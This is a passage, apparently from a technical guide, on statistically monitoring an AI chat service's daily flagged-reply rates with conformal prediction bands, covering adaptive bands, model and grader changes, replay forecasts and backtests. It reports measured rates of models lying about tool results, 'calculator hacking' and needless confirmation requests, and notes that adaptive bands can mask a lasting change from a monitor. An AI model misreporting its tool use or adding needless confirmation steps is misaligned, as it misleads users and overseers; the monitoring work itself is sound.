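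A step that has decayed for a year is too small to follow a sudden change. In the chat service, with a step of t^(−0.6) on the scores and a doubling after 365 days, the band would miss for about 390 more days before reaching the new level. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore let the operator raise the step again after detecting a shift. Their long-run bound still goes to zero if such increases are rare enough and the step doesn't decay too quickly between them.

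### Judging each day's coverage

Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, replace the long-run average with a stricter criterion. For each day, they take the probability that the band covers the new value, given all past data and any random numbers the method has used. The regret is the expected absolute difference between this probability and 1−α, summed over all days, so differences in opposite directions cannot cancel out. The rule with nine infinite bands for every empty one is off by 10 percentage points on nine days and by 90 on the tenth, so its regret over a year is about 66. The chat service's ordinary band has a regret of about 6 if the days are independent and nothing changes. The probability is conditional on the random numbers because otherwise a rule that drew infinite bands at random 90% of the time would have zero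 regret.

DriftOCP, a method from Liang and colleagues, tests for drift and uses the result to decide which past days belong in the calibration set. For scores fixed using separate data, its regret matches the best possible rate up to a logarithmic factor, whether the series changes abruptly a few times or drifts smoothly, and it needs no advance knowledge of the changes. However, Liang and colleagues assume that the observations are independent. Daily flag rates often aren't, and a drift test designed for independent days could classify the temporary effect of a long-running news story as a lasting change.

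### A simulated comparison

Stocker and colleagues also tested ACI in the November 2025 simulation that produced the results above for weighted and windowed bands. They generated 50 series from each of four processes. Each series had 900 observations, with 300 each for fitting, calibration and testing. Three processes were stationary, and in the fourth the mean rose at the first test point by one standard deviation of the noise. All methods used the same simple autoregressive forecast, which was never refitted, so any adaptation had to come from the conformal method. They ran ACI with a fixed calibration set and step sizes of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01.

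On the stationary series, ACI and ordinary split conformal prediction both covered about 90% with bands of similar width, so adaptation did not help. EnbPI also reached 90%, but its bands were the widest. Split conformal prediction with blocks of two or three observations fell short of the target on all three series. Stocker and colleagues report that after the shift, ACI stayed at or near 90% for all three step sizes, while the ordinary band covered only 84%.

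That result is not plausible for γ = 0.001. By the equation for α_{T+1}, an average miss rate of 10.5% over 300 steps would lower α_t by only 0.0015. A band at that level is almost identical to the unadjusted one, which missed 16% of the time. If errors are normally distributed and the shift lowers unadjusted coverage to 84%, the update rule implies average coverage of about 85% for γ = 0.001, 87% for γ = 0.005 and 88% for γ = 0.01. The comparison supports using ACI after a shift, but the recovery was probably slower and less complete than reported.

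### How adaptation hides a change

For a monitor, the equation behind the long-run guarantee is bad news. Rearranged, it gives the number of misses as

M = αT + (α₁ − α_{T+1})/γ.

Suppose the level of flags rises by 15% and stays there. To bring the miss rate back to 10%, α_t has to fall from 10% to about 1%. The rise therefore causes about 0.09/γ extra alarms in total, however long it lasts, which is about 18 for γ = 0.005 and two for γ = 0.05. The table gives the expected number of alarms in a year if the rise occurs on the first day.

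| Band | No change | Lasting rise of 15% | Lasting doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at α = 10% | 36 | 155 | 365 |
| ACI with γ = 0.005 | 36 | 55 | 56 |
| ACI with γ = 0.05 | 36 | 38 | 39 |

With γ = 0.05, an operator who counted alarms over the year could not tell whether a service's flags had doubled or stayed the same. The only clear sign would be three alarms in a row, which would be over by the fourth day. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in forecasting models that update themselves after deployment. The updated models adjusted to a lasting change within one forecast horizon, while the errors of the original, frozen model stayed high.

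### A fixed band beside an adaptive one

The usual solution is to use an adaptive band for forecasting and a fixed reference band for alarms. A value outside both bands suggests a new change, while a value outside only the fixed band may reflect an older change that the adaptive band has already adjusted to.

An alarm from the fixed band still doesn't show whether a change is harmless or harmful. After a lasting shift towards coding, the alarms continue until someone investigates and chooses a new reference period, as they would after a release. Standardised rates make this happen less often.

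After a large jump, a fixed band paired with an ACI band can also miss a second fault, because the fixed band is already raising an alarm every day and the ACI band may be infinite for more than a week. Quantile tracking works better with a fixed band because its limits stay finite.

### The working level as an alarm

Alternatively, the operator can keep only the adaptive band and watch α_t. By the equation above, α_t is its starting value minus γ times the number of misses in excess of the target, so a low α_t means that the band has widened. With the fixed calibration set, α_t settles at about 6.7% after a lasting rise of 5% in the level of flags, at 2.4% after a rise of 10%, and at about 1% after a rise of 15%. It stays low for as long as the change lasts, even though the misses return to their usual rate.

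The simplest such rule raises an alarm whenever the band becomes infinite. For γ = 0.05 and independent days, it would raise about 1.4 false alarms a year and detect a 15% rise after 11 days on average. But a fixed band at α = 0.5% does about as well, with 1.8 false alarms a year and the same average delay, and it is much easier to explain. A smaller γ would make smaller lasting changes visible, since the ordinary fluctuations of α_t hide a fall of three percentage points for γ = 0.05 but not for γ = 0.005. However, α_t can then take months to settle.

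The working level also doesn't reflect the size or direction of a miss. A day with 290 flags lowers it as much as a day with 480 or a day with unusually few. A 20% rise and a doubling have nearly the same effect on it, because both push it to the end of the calibration record. The long-run guarantee doesn't limit how often α_t drops when the service hasn't changed, so estimating a false-alarm rate requires further assumptions. Clustered misses would make that rate higher than it would be if days were independent.

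The signal also depends on keeping the calibration set fixed. If the set is a moving window of the latest 199 days, scores from after the jump gradually enter it. Once the window contains m of them, the level at which the band covers 90% of new days is about 0.1 × m/199. After 100 days, α_t would be back to around 5%, and after 199 days it would be back to around 10% and no longer reflect the doubling.

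## Model and grader updates

A release replaces the system that produced the calibration record. Under drift, the distribution changes only a little each day, so yesterday is a fair guide to today. A release can change the distribution by any amount, so last week's data may be no more informative about the new model than data from six months ago. Giving recent days more weight doesn't help. If no old day resembles the new ones, every total variation distance in Barber and colleagues' bound can equal 1. At a 90% target, the coverage bound is then above zero only if the new day holds more than 10% of the total weight, which makes the band infinite.

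The size of the break varies widely. In ChatGPT traffic, Williams and colleagues found that replies misstating or inventing tool results rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while harassment rose only from 56 to 63. Across their categories, the median variation within one deployment was larger than the median change between neighbouring deployments, but the largest changes came between deployments. OpenAI also updated system prompts during deployments, which may explain part of the variation within them. A release may therefore leave a metric largely unchanged, but the operator can't predict this from the old record.

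### Four changes that look alike

A jump in the flagged-output rate can come from a new model, a new system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), or a new safeguard, such as a filter that blocks some replies. It can also come from a new grader, which changes the verdicts but not the replies, or from a new sampling rule, such as one that includes business customers for the first time. The chart looks the same in every case, but a different comparison isolates each cause.

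| What changed | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Model | Both models answer the same prompts, with the same system prompt, safeguards and grader |
| System prompt or safeguard | One model answers the same prompts under the old and new settings |
| Grader | Both graders judge the same stored replies |
| Sampling rule | One grader judges the samples that both rules draw from the same day's traffic |

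A sampling rule can greatly affect a measured rate, as it does in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their transcripts. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) reports that WildChat's largest public release runs from April 2023 to July 2025 and contains only conversations that were not flagged as toxic. If this release were used to continue an earlier series of toxicity rates, the measured rate would drop sharply even though the chatbot had not changed.

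### Grading one sample twice

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) ran two toxicity classifiers, OpenAI's Moderation tool and Detoxify, on the same million conversations. Moderation flagged 5.18% of the chatbot's turns and 6.05% of the users' turns, while Detoxify flagged 3.91% and 8.12%. Switching from Moderation to Detoxify would therefore have lowered the chatbot's toxicity rate by a quarter and raised the users' rate by a third on identical text. An operator who changes classifiers needs to compare the old and new ones separately for each metric.

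Suppose the chat service has stored one day's 200,000 replies. The old grader flags 240 of them and the new one flags 300. Both flag 200 of the same replies, so the old grader alone flags 40 and the new one alone flags 100. The net difference of 60 has a standard error of about √(40 + 100), or 12 flags, if we treat the replies as independent. If the operator had instead compared the old grader's count on Monday with the new grader's on Tuesday, day-to-day variation alone would have given the difference a standard deviation of about 35. A language model can also grade the same reply differently on different runs, and running the old grader twice on the same sample would help measure this variation.

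A better grader can raise or lower the measured rate. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) compared three OpenAI models as judges of ChatGPT replies and found that the more capable ones detected more real problems while avoiding false alarms. Extra detections raise the rate, and fewer false alarms lower it.

Once the operator knows that the graders differ, the cleanest remedy is to regrade the calibration record with the new grader, so that the same grader scores old and new days and the band continues without a gap. For the chat service, this takes about 40 million verdicts. Regrading a random quarter of each day's replies takes only 10 million, and the formula for sd(N) allows for the extra noise. Multiplying every old count by 300/240 takes much less computation, but it assumes that the graders' ratio is the same every day. Williams and colleagues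 report evaluation rates for GPT-5 that OpenAI similarly recomputed after changing its graders, to make them comparable with GPT-5.4's.

The test on stored replies compares the graders only on the old model, and a grader may work less well on the new one. OpenAI's graders for misaligned behaviour read the model's reasoning as well as its reply. If a new model's reasoning is harder to read, these graders may flag fewer replies even though the model behaves no better. An operator who changes model and grader together should therefore run both graders on both models' replies or, better, make the changes a few weeks apart.

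### The June 2023 update in WildChat

In WildChat, the chatbot's turns were toxic more often than the users' turns in April and May 2023. After June, the chatbot's rate dropped sharply to below the users' rate. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to OpenAI's model update of 27 June. The comparison with users supports their explanation, because a simple decline in toxic requests should have lowered both rates.

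But they also suspended their GPT-4 service for budgetary reasons, and it had no traffic from July to October. The series has only one value per month, so the update and the loss of one of the two services fall at almost the same point. The chatbot's rate also kept falling in later months, which a single update would not explain. The pooled chart shows a drop at about the right time, but not how much of it the update caused. Separate rates for each model version would be more informative, so an operator should record them from the start.

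### Restarting calibration

The simplest response to a release is to discard the old scores and start again. The operator then needs 9 days of data for a finite 90% band and 99 days for a 99% band, by the formula for the minimum calibration size. These figures assume the new model's first days resemble later ones. Williams and colleagues began measuring GPT-5.4 a week after its release. An operator who also skips the first week would have the first finite 90% band on day 17.

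Recent releases have left little time for this. Williams and colleagues sampled traffic starting on 7 August 2025 for GPT-5, 12 November for GPT-5.1 and 11 December for GPT-5.2. Their GPT-5.4 sample starts on 12 March 2026, and counting back a week puts that release at about 5 March. The gaps are 97, 29 and about 84 days. An operator who restarted at each release would never have had a 99% band, and would have had a 90% band for only 20 of GPT-5.1's 29 days.

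The old band is still useful during the wait, but a value outside it now suggests only that the new model's rate differs from the old model's, not that a stable service has developed a fault. The people who read the flagged replies should decide whether the difference is acceptable.

### Running two models side by side

The operator can collect calibration scores before launch by sending part of the traffic to the new model. Suppose a random 10% of conversations go to the new model for two weeks. The new model then handles 20,000 conversations a day and gets about 24 flags a day. The estimated standard deviation of its daily rate is 0.026 percentage points, more than twice that of the full service, but each day still counts as one calibration day. After nine days the operator has enough scores for a finite 90% band on launch day, provided sd(N) correctly separates binomial noise from day-to-day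 noise.

Running both models side by side also lets us compare their rates directly. A news story that raises one model's rate will usually raise the other's, so much of the day-to-day variation cancels when we take the difference. If this shared variation cancels completely, the average difference over two weeks has a standard error of 0.007 percentage points, about 6% of the rate itself. A 15% rise would then be about 2.6 standard errors.

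This requires the operator to run two models at once and expose some users to the new one before knowing how it behaves. The comparison also depends on random assignment, because if users choose the new model themselves, its rate reflects who they are and what they ask.

### Replaying stored conversations

Williams and colleagues tested a method, which they call deployment simulation, that forecasts how often a new model's replies will be flagged before any user is exposed to it. They take a random user message from a recent conversation with the old model, delete everything after it, and have the new model write the next reply, which the usual grader then judges. The share of flagged replies is the forecast, which they check against the actual rate after release. OpenAI suggests that the method could estimate any property of a deployed model.

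The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments, including 700,000 with GPT-5.4. The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 in 20 categories before its release. They revised these forecasts in April 2026, after improving the replay system but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The table gives some of the results per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2 rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 rate |
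|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay method predicted the large rise in lying about tools almost exactly. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories that OpenAI also tests with prompts selected for having provoked misbehaviour before, replay got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those prompts.

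Replay did less well against the assumption that nothing would change. It gave the better forecast for GPT-5.4 in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It forecast better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9. Replay is therefore better at warning of a large change than at estimating the new level when little has changed.

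The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. This fault first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues show in retrospect that an automated audit of replayed replies would have found it before release. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. They trace most of the error to differences between the replay system and the live one. Comparing replays only with each other removed this source of error, and the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5.

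Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs, so Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 public WildChat conversations through o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 (*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, 2026). They compared the results in 19 categories with production rates, each estimated from roughly 200,000 conversations or more. The rates spanned four orders of magnitude, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the production rate. The replay also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in production, although the original conversations were two to three years old and came from other models.

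Sheahan and Carroll report forecast errors about 37 times as large for six categories they associate with agentic work (tasks that involve tools and many steps) as for the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of a factor of 3.6 across all eight categories of misaligned behaviour, since six of the eight are agentic. A few very large errors probably dominate the 37-fold figure. In any case, WildChat is a poor source for agentic categories, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

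### What a forecast can supply

A replay gives the operator a centre for the new band on launch day, but that centre should not be combined with the old limit. The forecast for sexual content, one of the better ones, was 16% too low. With an error of that size, the chat service would centre its band on 240 flags when the true mean was 287, and the old upper limit of 281 would produce false alarms on about 58% of days. After a restart, when the scores come from the new model, the same error would only widen the band, to about 84 flags either side of the centre instead of 47.

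Before launch, the operator can replay the old model on its past conversations and compare the result with the model's known rate. A discrepancy suggests a fault in the replay system. The check can miss a flaw in the simulated browser that barely affects the old model but greatly affects the new one.

The width is harder to obtain. The range that held for 95% of the WildChat forecasts would put the chat service's new level anywhere from 22 to 2,630 flags a day. The 95 predictions behind that range also aren't independent, because they come from only five models and 19 categories. The replay's sampling error can't be used to set the width either, for the same reason that a confidence interval can't serve as a prediction band.

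It seems more sensible to set the band's centre from a modest replay and its width from the first days of real traffic than to replay each of the 199 calibration days separately and build the band from the daily rates. With 10,000 conversations from each day, the expected count is 12 flags, and binomial noise of 29% would far exceed the day-to-day variation of 8%. Replaying the full volume would take about 40 million replies, and the rates would still come from old traffic, which lacks the requests that the new model's new abilities attract.

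### Past releases as calibration units

To have a guarantee on launch day, the operator has to calibrate on earlier launches. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, study grouped data, such as several measurements on each of several patients. They distinguish predicting another measurement on a known patient from predicting one on a new patient. Here a release corresponds to a patient and a day to a measurement. Once the new model has nine days of data, the operator can calibrate on those. Before that, the model is like a new patient, and hundreds of days of data from older models provide little more information than one day from each.

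Their simplest valid method draws one day at random from each past release and ranks the new day against them. If releases and their days are exchangeable in the same two-layer way as the earlier classrooms and children, the drawn days and the new day are exchangeable too. With nine past releases, the largest of the nine scores gives a 90% band. A 90% band with separately ranked lower and upper limits needs 19 past releases. For launch day, the operator can use the first day of each release instead of a random one. The days within a release then need not be exchangeable, which is useful if the first week is unusual.

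A random draw wastes data and makes the band depend on which observations are drawn. In a simulation with 100 groups of 100 observations, Dunn and colleagues repeated the draw on the same data and found that the upper limit varied between 1.6 and 3.6. Averaging the p-values from 100 draws narrowed the range to between 2.4 and 2.7, but they could then guarantee only 80% coverage for a 90% band. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* restores the 90% guarantee if the group sizes are also exchangeable.

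That paper also offers a version without random draws. With K past releases, each release gets a weight of 1/(K+1), split equally among its days, and an infinite score gets the remaining 1/(K+1). These weights determine the limit as they do in Barber and colleagues' method. With nine releases and α = 10%, the finite scores have exactly 90% of the weight, so the limit is the highest score on any day of any release. If each release lasted 60 days, the limit is the highest of 540 daily scores, and the band will usually be far too wide. Leaving out the infinite score makes the band narrower but lowers coverage when there are few groups. In a simulation with ten calibration groups and a target of 80%, coverage was 76.6% without the infinite score and 85.5% with it. With so few releases, using only the first day of each seems best.

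At the GPT-5 series' average gap of 70 days, the nine releases after the first take 21 months, and the 99 needed for a 99% band would take 19 years. Williams and colleagues recorded three changes in the rate for sexual content, by factors of 1.3, 1.7 and 1.2, which are enough for at most a 75% band. If the next change is exchangeable with these, it has a 75% chance of being no larger than the largest of them. For the chat service, that means a new level between 143 and 402 flags.

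Successive changes are also unlikely to be exchangeable. The rate of hateful content rose by a factor of 3.3 with GPT-5.1, fell by a factor of 2.1 with GPT-5.2 and rose by a factor of 2.2 with GPT-5.4. If each model's rate is an independent draw, an unusually high rate makes a fall more likely at the next update. The ratio of each model's actual rate to its replay forecast would be a better score, because it doesn't depend on the previous model's rate in this way. The operator would have to use the same replay method and grader for every model, or redo the old forecasts.

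### Change points that recur

*Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (Sun and Yu, 2025) proposes CPTC, a method for series that switch abruptly between a few states, such as day and night in electricity demand. A model predicts the probability of each state. CPTC keeps separate scores and a separate working level for each state, and adjusts the levels after hits and misses as adaptive conformal inference does. The final band is the union of the bands for the most probable states, with enough states included to reach a total probability of 1−α. When a state returns, CPTC can immediately use the scores and level it kept for that state.

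They prove that average coverage approaches the target in the long run. They call this result assumption-free, but the proof assumes that the frequencies of the true and predicted states converge and that each state has one fixed working level that gives the target coverage. Another of their theorems implies that, with perfect state predictions, the expected miss rate equals α over any number of steps. That can't be true for a state without past scores, because its band is infinite and never misses.

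CPTC's coverage was between 90% and 95% on three simulated and three real data sets, against a target of 90%. The table compares CPTC with adaptive conformal inference on four of the six.

| Data | CPTC coverage | CPTC width | ACI coverage | ACI width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with three states | 95.0% | 2.45 | 89.9% | 6.40 |
| Road traffic | 92.4% | 7.92 | 90.0% | 27.81 |
| Electricity | 91.2% | 139.75 | 89.8% | 45.74 |
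| Movements of dancing bees | 92.6% | 0.79 | 86.3% | 4.79 |

Sun and Yu use a strict standard that counts any coverage below 90% as a failure, even 89.9%. CPTC's narrower bands are a stronger argument for it than its coverage, though on the electricity data its bands were three times as wide. In the simulations, replacing half of the true state labels with wrong ones hardly affected coverage and widened the bands by 4% to 11%. The test series had only 60 to 300 steps. On series of 10,000 steps or more, CPTC's bands were wider than those of methods that keep retraining.

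A new model is a state that has never occurred, so CPTC has no scores for it and the operator must again wait nine days. The method is more useful when an operator withdraws a faulty release and returns to the previous model, or switches a safeguard on and off, because the operator then knows the state and doesn't have to predict it. If the scores are stored under the version of the model, system prompt, safeguards and grader that produced them, the operator can restore the old band the same day, as long as the traffic hasn't shifted since.

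## Testing whether misses exceed chance

Suppose the chat service's 90% band has missed on six of its first 30 days. The operator expected about three misses and has to decide whether six are due to chance or a sign that the band no longer fits the service.

Realised coverage varies from month to month even if nothing changes, for two reasons. The band's true coverage depends on the n calibration days, and by the Beta law its variance is about α(1−α)/n if days are independent. And a band with a true coverage of exactly 90% still misses more often in some months than in others. Over m independent test days, the share of covered days has a variance of α(1−α)/m. The variances add, so the standard error of realised coverage is

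√( α(1−α)(1/n + 1/m) ).

With n = 199, m = 30 and α = 10%, the standard error is 5.9 percentage points, so the shortfall of 10 points is 1.7 standard errors. The normal approximation gives a shortfall at least that large a probability of 4.5%, just under the customary 5%, but it is poor when the expected number of misses is only three. Averaging the binomial distribution over the Beta law gives the exact distribution for independent days, under which six or more misses have a probability of 8.7%. An exact one-sided test at the 5% level would require at least seven misses.

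If misses cluster, six in a month are even less surprising. In the two-state chain used earlier, the long-run variance is five times that of independent misses. The standard error grows to about 13 points, which makes the shortfall only 0.76 standard errors. A band with a true coverage of 90% would have six or more misses in about one in five 30-day windows.

### A central limit theorem for dependent days

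Zhai and colleagues prove that the formula also holds for dependent days, in the limit of long windows, if a long-run variance σ² replaces α(1−α). Let q be the ideal limit, which exactly 90% of scores stay within, and let Iₜ be 1 if day t's score is at most q and 0 otherwise. Then

σ² = the sum of Cov(I₀, I_h) over all lags h, positive, negative and zero.

Lag zero contributes α(1−α), and the other lags add the effect of dependence. In the two-state chain, the covariance at lag h is 0.09 × (2/3)^|h|, which sums to 0.45 over all lags. The theorem requires the series to be stationary, the score distribution to be smooth near q, and Θ to be finite. Θ is a measure of dependence that Zhai and colleagues define by changing one shock. Under these conditions, the error in realised coverage divided by σ√(1/n + 1/m) approaches a standard normal distribution as n and m both grow.

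The main step of the proof shows how calibration noise affects coverage. Suppose that, by chance, only 88% of the calibration scores lie below q. The calibrated limit is set above about 90% of them, so it is higher than q, and the band's true coverage is about 92%. In general, the error in realised coverage is approximately the share of test scores below q minus the share of calibration scores below q. These shares have variances of about σ²/m and σ²/n. They are slightly dependent because the test days directly follow the calibration days, but this dependence comes mainly from the few days near the join, so it is negligible in long windows.

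The standard error should include calibration noise if the operator wants to know whether the service has changed since calibration, because a limit set too low by chance causes extra misses even in an unchanged service. If the operator only wants to know whether this particular band covers less than 90% of days, those extra misses count as undercoverage, so the standard error excludes calibration noise and is σ/√m.

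A guarantee for finite windows would avoid the normal approximation. Oliveira and colleagues give one for the share of covered test days, based on concentration over both the calibration and test periods. It is too loose to use for the chat service. Even for independent days, a standard inequality guarantees with 95% confidence only that at least about 53% of the 30 days will fall inside the band.

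### Estimating the variance from blocks

The operator doesn't know σ² and has to estimate it from the calibration record. Zhai and colleagues use separate blocks of days.

1. Mark each calibration day 1 if its score is at most the calibrated limit, and 0 otherwise.
2. Cut the record into B blocks of ℓ consecutive days and ignore any days left over.
3. Compute the share of ones in each block.
4. Average the squared differences between these shares and their mean, and multiply by ℓ. The result estimates σ².
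5. Multiply its square root by √(1/n + 1/m) to get the standard error.

If misses cluster, some blocks contain many and others almost none, so the share of misses varies more between blocks than it would if the days were independent. The blocks must be long enough to contain most of the dependence, but there must be enough of them to estimate a variance. Zhai and colleagues set the block length ℓ to n^(2/3), rounded down. For 199 days, this gives five blocks of 34 days, with 29 days left over.

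Suppose the five blocks contain 1, 7, 2, 5 and 2 days above the limit. The estimate of σ² is then 0.148, compared with 0.09 for independent days, and the standard error is 7.5 percentage points. The 10-point shortfall is 1.3 standard errors.

A variance estimated from five blocks is very uncertain, so Zhai and colleagues replace the normal critical value with √(B/(B−1)) times the critical value of Student's t distribution with B−1 degrees of freedom. The square root corrects for dividing by B rather than B−1 in step 4. For a one-sided 5% test with five blocks, the critical value rises from 1.64 to 2.38. The operator in this example would reject only if the band had covered 21 days or fewer.

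### How well the tests work in simulations

Zhai and colleagues tried the tests on two kinds of series whose values are uncorrelated but whose volatility persists. In the ARCH series, today's volatility depends on the size of yesterday's value, while in the stochastic volatility series it follows a separate hidden process. The researchers simulated 10,000 series for each setting, with calibration and test windows of equal length. With 524,288 observations in each window, the standard deviation of realised coverage was 1.40 times as large for ARCH, and 1.97 times as large for stochastic volatility, as it would be if the days were independent.

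The table shows how often two-sided tests at the 5% level rejected 90% coverage although nothing had changed.

| Test | ARCH, 512 per window | ARCH, 524,288 | Stochastic volatility, 512 | Stochastic volatility, 524,288 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent-days formula | 14.4% | 16.0% | 30.6% | 32.1% |
| Block estimate, normal critical value | 10.5% | 5.5% | 12.9% | 5.6% |
| Block estimate, Student-t critical value | 4.8% | 5.0% | 6.2% | 5.2% |

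The independent-days formula did not improve with more data, because it leaves out the covariances. The Student-t correction worked well even with 512 observations, which allow only eight blocks.

But for a daily metric, two windows of 512 observations take almost three years to collect. The chat service has 199 calibration days and 30 test days, so these results are weak evidence about its monthly check. The theory also assumes a stationary series and a forecasting rule trained on independent data, whereas the chat service's centre comes from the 60 days just before calibration. Using those days is probably harmless because the centre is a constant, but drift is a problem. If usage shifted during calibration, the shift also makes the block shares differ, which inflates the standard error and makes a later fault harder to detect.

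### Long memory

The central limit theorem requires covariances that shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. When they don't, the series has long memory. Zhai and colleagues study a model in which each forecast error is a weighted sum of past normal shocks. The weight of a shock j steps back shrinks like j^(−β), where β is between 1/2 and 1 and a smaller β means longer memory.

The errors have long memory for every β in this range. But a miss depends only on the absolute size of the error, and the covariances of the absolute errors decay faster, at order h^(2−4β). If β is above 3/4, these covariances have a finite sum and realised coverage behaves as before. Below 3/4, the error in realised coverage shrinks only like n^(1−2β), and its limiting distribution is not normal. At β = 0.6, halving the typical coverage error takes 32 times as much data. Even with about a million observations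 in each window, 95% of simulated series had realised coverage between 84.3% and 94.0%.

Two common corrections for serial dependence fail when long memory is strong. The moving-block bootstrap joins randomly chosen blocks of the calibration record into artificial series and recalculates the coverage of each. A heteroskedasticity and autocorrelation consistent (HAC) estimator sums the estimated covariances up to a maximum lag. Neither captures dependence beyond the block length or maximum lag, and that dependence contributes much of the variance. Zhai and colleagues compared both with block sampling, which they adapted from earlier work on strongly dependent series. The table gives rejection rates for a 5% test when nothing had changed.

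| β | Observations per window | Block sampling | Moving-block bootstrap | HAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4,096 | 8.9% | 11.0% | 10.8% |
| 0.9 | 1,048,576 | 5.2% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 4,096 | 13.9% | 32.1% | 27.5% |
| 0.6 | 1,048,576 | 5.7% | 44.4% | 43.8% |

Block sampling repeats the calibration and testing on short stretches of the calibration record. From every possible starting point, the operator calibrates a band on b observations and measures its coverage on the observations that follow, keeping the same ratio of calibration to test data as in the real problem. The spread of these coverage errors, scaled down to the full length of the record, shows how far realised coverage can deviate by chance. The scaling depends on β, which the method estimates by comparing the variability of sums over two block lengths, one twice as long as the other. Zhai and colleagues prove that block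 sampling is valid in large samples for all β between 1/2 and 1, but only for Gaussian errors.

The chat service has too little data for this. Under the same rule for b, each miniature band would have 34 days for calibration and five for testing, so each coverage figure would be a multiple of 20%.

### New England's electricity demand

Zhai and colleagues also tested a band for hourly electricity demand in New England. They took the published day-ahead forecasts, corrected them for calendar effects using data from 2023, calibrated a 90% band on 2024, and tested it on 2025. Each window had 8,760 hours. The band extended 549 megawatts on either side of the forecast and covered 91.2% of test hours.

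The formula that assumes independent hours puts realised coverage between 89.1% and 90.9% in 95 cases out of 100. The observed coverage falls outside this range, so the test rejects chance as the explanation for the misses, with a p-value below 0.01. Block sampling, applied to the same data, forecasts and band, gives a range of 84.4% to 93.5% and a p-value of 0.56, so it does not reject chance.

Zhai and colleagues find the block sampling result more credible. They are surely right that hourly forecast errors are not independent, but the wide range comes from pairs of blocks that each span about 35 days within a single year, scaled up using an estimated β of 0.63. Seasonal changes that the calendar correction missed would also make those blocks differ, and one year of data can hardly distinguish these changes from long memory. The range is also so wide that a fall in coverage to 85% would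 have passed the test. Failing to reject 90% is therefore weak evidence that the band is sound.

### Backtests from banking

Banks have for decades counted misses to test their value-at-risk estimates. Value-at-risk is a loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days, often 1%, and a backtest checks whether larger losses occur about that often. *Bayesian Analysis of Value-at-Risk with Product Partition Models* (2008) describes the backtest under the Basel II banking rules, which counts the days with larger losses over the past year. *Testing Marginal and Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction for Non-Stationary Time Series* (Retzlaff, Schlembach and colleagues, 2025) establishes a formal equivalence between conformal prediction and value-at-risk, so the same backtests apply to prediction bands. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) sorts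 backtests by whether they examine the number of misses, their independence, or both.

The standard test of the number is Kupiec's. If x of m days are misses, its statistic is

2[ x·ln( (x/m)/α ) + (m−x)·ln( (1−x/m)/(1−α) ) ],

and a 5% test rejects if this exceeds 3.84. Six misses in 30 days give 2.66, so the band passes. The test treats days as independent and the miss rate as exactly α when nothing is wrong, which ignores calibration noise. This matters more as the test window grows. With 199 calibration days and a year of independent test days, Kupiec's test would reject about 24% of bands on services that hadn't changed.

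Christoffersen's test checks for clustering by comparing the share of misses on days after a miss with the share on days after a hit. Suppose the six misses came in two separate runs of three, with hits before and after each run. Four of the six days after a miss were then misses, compared with two of the 23 days after a hit. The likelihood-ratio statistic for equal chances is 8.3, well above the threshold of 3.84, so the 30 days fail this test even though they pass the test on the number of misses. The threshold relies on an approximation that is rough for so few transitions.

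A band with the right marginal coverage can still miss in clusters, so failing this test does not necessarily mean the band is faulty. But it does mean that the standard error that assumes independent days is too small, so the test is worth running before judging the number of misses.

Christoffersen's test compares only neighbouring days. Engle and Manganelli's dynamic quantile test, which *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) sets out, regresses each day's miss indicator minus α on its earlier values and on anything else known beforehand. If the band is right, every coefficient is zero, including the intercept. An operator could include a weekend indicator to test directly for the seasonal fault in which a constant band misses three weekend days in ten.

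*Temporal Conformal Prediction (TCP)* (2025) gives an example in which only the regression detects a problem. The lower limit of a conformal band for Bitcoin returns had 27 misses in 1,448 observations, where a 2.5% rate would give about 36. The p-values were 0.11 for the test of the number of misses, 0.53 for the test of clustering, and 0.006 for the regression-based dynamic quantile test. The 2.5% rate is only a reference point, since a two-sided 95% band doesn't have to split its misses equally between its two ends.

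Retzlaff and colleagues applied backtests to conformal methods on synthetic, electricity and financial series and found faults that average coverage and width had not revealed. The Dynamic Binary Test and Geometric Conformal Backtesting were particularly good at identifying dependence and miscalibration caused by drift or by changes in the input variables.

### How long the window must be

Suppose the band's coverage falls from 90% to 80% on the first test day and stays there. Over 30 independent days, the exact test rejects only if there are at least seven misses. With a 20% miss rate, it therefore detects the drop only about 39% of the time.

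To notice it 80% of the time with a one-sided 5% test, the drop of 0.10 has to equal 1.64 standard errors at 90% coverage plus 0.84 standard errors at 80%. If the band's true coverage before the fall were exactly 90%, with no calibration noise, this would require

0.10 = 1.64 × √(0.09/m) + 0.84 × √(0.16/m),

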